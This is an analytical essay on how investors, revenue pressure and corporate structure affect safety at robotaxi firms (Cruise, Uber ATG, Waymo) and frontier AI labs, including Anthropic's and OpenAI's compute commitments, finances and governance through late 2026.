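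The buyout also ended a debate about whether Cruise should have its own IPO, according to Fortune (2022). GM now owned about 80% of the company and wanted it to bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, obtained permits in Phoenix, and explored services in Austin, Nashville, Dubai and Japan. In its annual report for 2022, GM promised self-driving services "as soon as possible", with safety as "the gating metric".

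It was regulators who visibly slowed the expansion. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the company halve its fleet.

The tranche and the revenue target are documented, but the claim that they made Cruise expand before its cars were ready is an inference. The main investigation of the company did not address it.

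### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side-on collision, and the car began to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Fortune (2024). She survived with severe injuries.

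Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. What each audience learned varied:

- Cruise tried to show the mayor's office, the DMV and the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA a 45-second video of the whole accident. Internet problems probably kept them from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.
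- NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. The DMV got its copy ten days later.
- San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.
- Cruise says that the utilities commission declined an offer to see the video.
- Journalists saw only a version that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. Cruise chose not to correct this once it knew more.

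Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on correcting early news stories that held Cruise's car responsible for the first collision. But the firm had not interviewed any regulators and could not determine which video the DMV saw. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

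Quinn's report is least informative about GM, the investor. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's, although GM was also the law firm's client. The report therefore cannot show whether GM's revenue target affected Cruise's behaviour. Smith also found that Cruise finally described the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA "at the urging of GM". This is the clearest documented case in either programme of an owner pushing for more openness, though it came a month after the accident, when the DMV had already acted.

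Luu, a software engineer who published an annotated summary of the report, thought the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large companies. If he is right, investors who know the industry might have seen nothing to correct.

### The 2023 halt and the 2024 closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company then stopped driverless operations nationwide. Vogt resigned in November. By mid-December, much of the senior leadership had left and Cruise had dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff.

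Cruise's three penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum next to the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company since 2016. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise offered the utilities commission $75,000 in a case that could have cost it $1.5 million. The commission settled for $112,500. In September 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Two months later Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more charitable conclusion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, because it had no business in California without them.

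GM kept funding Cruise after the suspension, though it cut spending. It put in another $850 million in mid-2024, and Cruise's cars returned to a few cities with human drivers on board. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis. It cited the time and money needed to build the business and the growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

A regulator stopped the cars in 2023 over safety and candour, and the owner ended the business in 2024 over its expected returns. The accident probably contributed to the closure, since Cruise lost a year and much of its goodwill among officials while Waymo expanded. But investors could also give up on self-driving without a comparable crash, as Ford and Volkswagen did when they shut down their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022.

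Neither record has an example of an investor slowing the programme before somebody was hurt. GM had the best opportunity because it owned most of Cruise, though Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely operated independently. Investors could still have prevented accidents in other programmes, for example by insisting on a second operator. Those cases would be hard to find because there would be no crash to investigate. These two programmes are well documented because they went wrong.

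### Waymo

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google, and for its first decade it relied on the profits of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It did not open a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix until October 2020. Earlier that year it had raised $2.25 billion from carmakers and private equity groups, and it raised another $5.6 billion in 2024 in a round led by Alphabet.

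By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reported that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That distance is too short to show how much safer Waymo is when it comes to deaths, because US drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over the same distance.

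Waymo's cars have failed in new ways despite their good average record. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). Here too, a regulator acted before any investor visibly did.

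Waymo's history is consistent with the idea that patient investors make a programme safer, but with two failures and one survivor, other differences could also explain the outcome. Alphabet could pay for a decade of testing without a launch, while ATG's managers feared that one disappointing ride would end their project. However, Cruise also had a large, profitable parent and an investor that had agreed to wait seven years, and Waymo expanded fastest after it took outside money. Waymo also started four years before Cruise and six before ATG, and it may have had better engineers or better luck.

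The cases are useful as evidence of how pressure can affect a safety decision. ATG removed the second operator because it wanted more test miles. The company gave that reason itself, and the NTSB found that the change had removed a safeguard. Establishing how often this happens, and whether investors are usually behind it, would require studying many more companies.

### How cars differ from AI models

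A car crash has a visible victim. Police arrive, witnesses and cameras record the scene, and the car's own data can time each error to within a tenth of a second. But if a criminal uses an AI model to plan a fraud or an attack, nobody may ever learn that the model helped, and investors cannot react to harm they don't hear about. Waymo can also compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, while most of the dangers that worry AI researchers have no similar benchmark.

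The harm from a car is also local. A car running ATG's software killed one person in one city, and the company stopped testing everywhere the next day. All its Volvos had the same flaw because they ran the same software, but each could endanger only the people around it. A model can reach millions of users within hours of its release. A lab also cannot take back a model once the public has downloaded it, whereas Waymo can take its cars off the freeway immediately.

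Permits made the largest difference in practice. California was able to shut down Cruise's driverless service in 22 days because the company needed the state's permission to operate. In 2018, Arizona required almost nothing of a company that tested with an operator on board, and its governor suspended ATG's testing only after Herzberg's death. US labs need no licence to release a model, so their position is closer to Uber's in Arizona than to Cruise's in California.

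## The cost of frontier AI, the need for revenue and the number of competitors

Uber and GM gave up on self-driving cars largely because of the cost, which left Waymo with fewer rivals. Frontier AI requires firms to commit much more money before they can compete than self-driving cars do. High costs might make the AI race less intense by limiting the number of labs in it. They also force labs to earn revenue, which could make labs either more careful or more hurried.

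### What models and data centres cost

The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold each year since 2016, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*. Sam Altman said GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost more than $100 million. At that growth rate, a frontier model trained in 2026 would cost more than $3 billion.

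The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model, because researchers use far more computing power on experiments. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that two leading labs each spent over ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as on the final runs of the models they released that year. It also compares ten models' lifetime revenue, at an assumed 60% profit margin, with the cost of their final runs, and finds that the median model earned 2.6 times that cost. These rough estimates suggest that a typical model earns enough to cover its final run but not the research behind it.

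Anthropic's accounts show that its spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in a year to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). Spending then rose another 77% to $9.86 billion in the third quarter, or about $107 million a day.

Cloud companies build most of the data centres. In February, *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) put the largest cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at around $700 billion, including $200 billion from Amazon. Much of the capacity this pays for serves customers other than the labs.

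OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. In November 2025 Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but a few months later the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. OpenAI doesn't publish its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much it would owe if it stopped growing.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's first public filing left the total for its compute commitments blank. Mowshowitz read the filing and put the total at roughly $800 billion, but journalists who read it gave lower figures. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) includes chip leases and gives as much as $750 billion.

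Anthropic disclosed the missing figure a week later as $895.4 billion, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). On 10 November it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), so the $800 billion estimate was about 11% too low. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Including those contracts would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

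Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this money in the year to September 2027, about $381 billion between then and the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest by 2045. Payments in the middle period average $117 billion a year, 1.7 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The company can pay the first year's bills from savings, but it needs to grow to pay the later ones.

The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind the lab:

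- Google, Amazon and Microsoft must receive at least $276.2 billion between them, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. If it bought only $100 billion of Google's $121.3 billion, for example, it would owe the other $21.3 billion and get nothing for it.
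- Anthropic can cancel parts of its $44.9 billion Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver the capacity.
- About $213.8 billion of the commitments, roughly a quarter, come with termination rights or depend on conditions such as a supplier obtaining finance or permits. Only $4.3 billion of this falls due in the first year.
- SpaceX has agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Either side could leave the original May 2026 deal, worth up to $45 billion, at 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*.

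### Who can still compete

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models in late 2026. Meta and SpaceX's xAI also have the money and chips to compete at the frontier. All five were already developing large models in 2023. At the growth rate Epoch estimates, the cost of a training run has risen about 14-fold since then without forcing any of them out.

Several smaller labs stopped competing at the frontier. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but in 2024 Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff and paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, and Google made one with Character.AI. Many of these labs' researchers went to work for richer competitors, so the number of labs fell more than the effort going into AI did.

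xAI survived by merging. It combined with Musk's social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought the result in February 2026. SpaceX now rents to Anthropic some of the capacity of Colossus, the cluster that xAI built for its own models. It therefore earns money from a competitor's growth, and chips that it rents out cannot train xAI's next model.

Investors have also funded new labs, though it seems easier to raise money to start a lab than to keep one at the frontier. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Murati's company raised $2 billion in its first round, a huge sum for a start-up, but that would cover only about 19 days of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate of spending.

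### Chinese labs, cheap followers and chip controls

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese labs and are some months behind the leading American models. The Chinese labs have much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The capability gap had nevertheless stayed fairly constant, although Zhipu's chief executive thought it might be widening.

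A poorer lab can try to make up for its lack of chips by inventing better methods, copying those of its rivals or training on their models' answers. Epoch AI doubted that invention favours poorer labs, because testing new ideas also takes a lot of compute. Copying is quicker. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. But the leading labs can copy too, especially from models that a rival has published.

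Training on a stronger model's answers, loosely called distillation, helps followers most. Epoch AI guessed that it could make a lab's compute several times more effective, though not ten times. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Small models trained this way lose much of the stronger model's ability. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33.8% on a graduate-level science test, compared with R1's 71.5%. A leading lab can also limit distillation by keeping its best model to itself or offering it only to selected customers.

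US export controls limit what Chinese labs can buy, however much money they raise. In April, Epoch AI thought the compute gap was unlikely to narrow for two or three years because of these controls and China's weak chip production, though it noted that labs could smuggle chips or rent them abroad. The United States has since made renting harder. From 19 November 2026, advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

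Low-cost followers both weaken and strengthen the incentive to race. If a rival can copy a model within months, being first is less profitable. But a leader whose advantage fades that quickly has to keep training new models to retain its customers. Silicon Continent argues that labs therefore "cannot stop and harvest" the profits from their existing models. Chip controls weaken both effects. They give American labs a longer lead, which the labs could use for testing, but also make that lead worth more to whichever lab gets it.

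### Whether high costs reduce racing

High costs have probably prevented a race among dozens of labs. Most of the race models predict that having fewer competitors makes the race safer, at least when the labs would otherwise divide a fixed pool of resources. But the field is still not small or settled enough for labs to slow down without risk of being overtaken. Three companies are close enough to overtake one another with a single release, and two more have rich parent companies that could finance another attempt.

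Abundant capital has kept the number of frontier labs from shrinking. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $25 billion in April 2026, two months after investing in OpenAI. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft fund both labs and benefit from having several strong customers for their chips and cloud services, so they have a reason to rescue a lab that might otherwise fail.

High costs are also partly a product of the race. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that compete for a few dominant positions. Each commits money early to get a head start and ignores how this reduces its rivals' chances. Together they invest about 50% more than would be efficient, or around three times the efficient amount if demand responds less to price. Part of the apparent cost of entry therefore comes from rivals' heavy spending. The model measures wasted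 investment, not danger, but it gives a reason to doubt that high costs will reduce racing among the firms that can still afford them.

### Revenue and the cost of a pause

Anthropic and OpenAI are both growing fast, but their finances are very different.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
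| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of stock pay |

Anthropic's results come from Rijo, and its adjusted margin, which excludes stock pay and non-cash donations, comes from the research firm Sacra. OpenAI's figures come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The two companies' revenues are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts everything that cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

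Anthropic attributed its loss mainly to $2 billion of donation charges and $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. It preferred to pay those prices rather than wait for cheaper chips. Its operations still brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI has not published its cash flow, and its operating loss is not the same as the cash it spent.

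Paying customers give a lab a strong reason to make its models reliable. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reported, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. The lab could therefore lose sales within weeks if a model is unreliable.

These customers can leave a slow lab as easily as a careless one, so they also reward speed. Mowshowitz linked Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the way another handled their data, but also to OpenAI's impressive Astra model. OpenAI won business with new models and "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

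Anthropic would find it expensive to stop selling its models because it has fixed bills to pay. A three-month halt would cost it about $17 billion in revenue while it still owed roughly $18 billion for compute. It could survive this because at the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay such bills for seven quarters without any revenue, ignoring wages and other costs. Its stock-market listing has since brought in more. A lab with OpenAI's losses would be much less able to withstand a halt.

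Pausing research while continuing to sell existing models would be far cheaper. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and notes that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chips no longer used to train new models could serve waiting customers, so the contracts alone would not penalise a research pause. But some chips might be poorly suited to serving customers, and customers would eventually leave if competitors' models became better.

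The larger obstacle to a long pause is Anthropic's promised growth. The company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculated in June that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter pace. Investors have since valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, which would be hard to justify with today's models alone.

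### Customers and researchers compete for chips

Chips used to serve customers cannot be used at the same time to build a stronger model, so customer demand could slow the race. This effect seems to be weakening at Anthropic. Gan calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, even though sales were growing rapidly. He infers that Anthropic turns away some business to keep chips for research, and therefore values that research more than the lost revenue.

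An investor seeking as much revenue as possible this quarter would want a lab to move chips from capability research to serving customers, which would slow the research. Impatience for a new model could have the opposite effect. The investors who set Anthropic's valuation evidently care more about its future products than about its current revenue.

In a companion paper, Gan examines where a regulator should find extra compute for safety research, starting from the same full-speed takeoff as in his race model. If customers give up enough compute to raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, when the knowledge can still protect against nearly all the later danger, the same loss of service reduces the chance to about 51%.

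Taking the compute from capability research instead gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that researchers will release after takeoff. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of takeoff by about three days. Gan finds that the lab should take extra safety compute from customers rather than research if customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute after takeoff. Below that level, the lab should slow its research as well.

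The answer changes if capability research uses more than 64% of a lab's compute to begin with. Slowing research then costs less than cutting service to customers, however much compute customers could use. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety work at Anthropic should take compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share might be below 64%. His result also depends on how he values lost service. Still, it suggests that investors can have both safety and revenue if they accept slower progress towards the next model.

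### What a funding drought would do

If investors became unwilling to finance AI, OpenAI would probably suffer first. The $11 billion it had raised by early November roughly equaled its adjusted operating loss for a single quarter. Anthropic has large reserves, while Google and Meta can use their advertising profits. A funding shortage might therefore remove one of the three leaders without stopping the other two. If OpenAI's researchers and chips then went to its competitors, as Inflection's staff went to Microsoft, the remaining labs could become stronger.

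Before it fails, a lab short of cash might take risks it would otherwise avoid, as the accident records of airlines and factories suggest. OpenAI's recent behaviour offers only mild support for this concern. In February it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, although Altman had earlier called advertising a "last resort", as Landymore recalls in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Advertising doesn't make a model dangerous, but the decision shows that a lab may abandon a stated preference when it needs revenue.

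A shortage of capital would be most likely to reduce racing if funding tightened gradually. Labs and cloud companies could then cancel data centres before building them. Some of Anthropic's suppliers need outside finance to buy chips, and Radar Digital reports that without it their capacity could arrive late or not at all. Compute would therefore grow more slowly for several labs at once, and none would have to fail.

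If funding suddenly dried up, labs would already have installed the chips and signed the contracts. They could still train and release new models, and they would have urgent bills to pay. In the Bank for International Settlements model, larger booms end in deeper busts, indebted firms sell specialised hardware at a loss, and one firm's failure can spread to others through their investments in each other. This contagion is worse in a more concentrated industry, so having fewer labs could make the group more fragile. Cheap second-hand chips could also let new competitors, or a state, enter the market.

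Anthropic has tried to avoid buying more compute than it can pay for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute purchases around a low forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible demand, according to EconoTimes. He also acknowledged that a lab with too little capacity loses customers to competitors. A lab that bought for the average forecast would grow faster if demand met that forecast, but would be more likely to run out of money if demand fell short.

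## What investors can make a lab do

An investor who dislikes how a lab spends its money, or how fast it releases models, can try to change the lab's behaviour through formal or informal power. Formal power comes from law and contracts, and includes votes, board seats, vetoes and conditions on payments. Informal power comes from what the investor could do later, such as refusing to join the next funding round, supplying scarce chips to a rival or hiring away the lab's staff.

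*Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 research proposal, raises the possibility that the labs have escaped their investors' influence altogether. Even if only profit-seeking labs survive in the long run, investors often fail in the short run to stop a company from ruining itself, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. One reader replied that informal power deserved more attention than formal power, citing the 2023 crisis at OpenAI.

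### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four of the six directors made the decision: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The board ran the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's commercial arm. Investors had bought a right to some of the commercial arm's profits, but no say in who managed it. OpenAI had told them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

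| Party | Formal power over Altman's job | Informal power |
|---|---|---|
| The non-profit's directors | Complete | Little |
| Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion | None | Supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its technology and could hire its staff |
| Thrive Capital and other venture investors | None | Could withhold future money, including money for employees' shares |
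| Employees | None | Could leave together |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of Altman's dismissal just before the public did. Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return, but weekend talks failed, and on Sunday night OpenAI's directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it.

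Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Of the directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The directors had the legal right to hold out, but they would have controlled a company with almost no employees. Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible because it had the chips and the licence they needed to continue their work. The reader of the 2024 proposal added that OpenAI had to consider future investors, who would judge it by how it had treated existing ones.

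Employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and employees had reason to doubt it would go through without Altman. The sale went ahead after he returned. But many were loyal to him or angry that the directors had explained so little, so nobody can tell how many would have signed without the sale.

People still disagree about whether Altman's dismissal concerned safety. An independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Toner later said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the mission required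 it. Nobody has shown that the dispute was about whether to release a particular model.

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the only earlier company they know of whose investors accepted self-appointed guardians of a mission. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission but kept control of operations. In 2021 those directors decided to end the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever responded by giving the licensee what it needed to sell there permanently.

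Fried and Reiter argue that such guardians can hurt investors and defeat their own purpose. At OpenAI, for instance, some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to found potential competitors. Fried and Reiter concede that two companies are a small sample. Both cases also show that a legal right to protect a mission gives little protection when an investor controls what the company needs to operate.

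### Money that depended on restructuring

Investors in OpenAI's later rounds put their demands in writing. In October 2024 a group led by Thrive invested $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. They could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not turn itself into a more conventional for-profit company within two years. Its existing structure capped investors' profits, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and gave anything above the cap to the non-profit.

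SoftBank set a tighter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total would fall to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year.

Microsoft's existing contracts also gave it leverage, because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. In the resulting deal, Microsoft received roughly 27% of the new company, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

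The investors did not get everything OpenAI was prepared to give them. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the non-profit. SoftBank still invested the full amount. It had enough leverage to obtain ordinary shares without a profit cap, but the law limited what OpenAI could offer.

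Altman also wanted the new structure, because it would make raising money easier, but the investors' conditions made delay expensive. The change matters for the race too, because removing the profit cap increased what OpenAI's investors could gain from an enormous success. The cap had worked somewhat like a windfall clause at a single lab.

### What OpenAI's foundation controls

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Employees and investors other than Microsoft received about 47%. The foundation alone still appoints and removes the company's directors.

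The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached safety conditions. Under a memorandum with California, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions, a rule that ordinary public benefit corporations don't have.

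The people who hold these powers may be reluctant to use them. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. Delaware therefore gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not also serve on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote.

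OpenAI's chief executive still ordinarily decides whether to release a model, after advice from an internal safety group. The committee would have to step in to stop him. Outsiders might never learn whether it had, because, as Aprill pointed out, OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself.

Investors could also try to have the conditions loosened. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made a stock-market listing difficult. Elon Musk, an early donor, tried to hold OpenAI to its non-profit origins by suing over its turn towards profit, but a jury found in May 2026 that he had brought his claims too late, The Information reported.

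### Anthropic's trust and share classes

Anthropic chose its structure before it went public, and used its listing to reduce investors' formal power further. It describes five classes of shares in its prospectus.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
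| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Class F share separates control from wealth almost completely. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the co-founders could give away 98% of their shares and still hold the Class F share. Issuing new stock does not dilute its votes. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that their votes would generally not affect any election or resolution.

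Outside shareholders could decide a vote if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, because its votes then follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so hostile shareholders could not replace all the directors in a single year.

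Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture funds usually buy, elected one of Anthropic's seven directors. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that an earlier version of the company's charter required either this director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions, which a confidential agreement listed. After the listing, the co-founders' votes decide who fills the three seats that the trust does not fill.

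The trust has less control over the fourth of its board seats than over the other three, although news reports usually credit it with four of the seven. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust elects three directors by itself. It nominates a fourth, who could break a tie, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Ortutay expected the founders to control this committee. Its members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the sister of the chief executive.

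The trust had four members and one empty seat at the time of the filing. The members were the global-health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national-security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made his career in AI safety research, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees can advise the company and choose directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management.

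Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders could remove the trustees, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They think it makes the trustees less dangerous to investors but also less able to pursue their mission. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), dissolving the trust now takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the votes of shareholders entitled to vote, so investors can no longer do it without the founders' consent.

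### How a dispute over a delayed model could play out

Roberto Tallarita, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, described to NPR how Anthropic's trust might lose a fight over safety. In his example, some people at Anthropic want to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, but the founders and employees think it is safe enough to release. If the trustees insist on the delay, the founders and employees could ally against them and take away their power.

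The trustees would already have a hard time delaying a risky release, because they cannot order a delay themselves and would have to work through the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide on risky releases. If the directors sided with management, the trust could replace the three it elects on its own, but it would still be one vote short of a majority unless the nominating committee agreed to replace the fourth.

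Tallarita expects the share price to react to a safety decision that hurts profits, so if the directors did order the delay, investors would have reasons to put pressure on the company. If the price fell, employees would lose money too, since they hold an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's equity. The founders could then threaten to dissolve the trust, and the trustees might give way without a vote.

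A single founder could block this by refusing to join the other six. Employees might also side with the trustees, since many joined Anthropic for its focus on safety. The OpenAI crisis showed that staff can overrule a board by acting together, and Anthropic's staff could use the same power to stop a founder from rushing. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over the safety of new systems and not to give in to business pressure. A lab's structure is hard to judge until a delay costs it a lot of money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

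### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders at the parent companies of three other labs either, so a shareholder proposal on AI safety cannot pass there without the founders' support. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the stock, and Musk kept voting control of SpaceX when he listed it.

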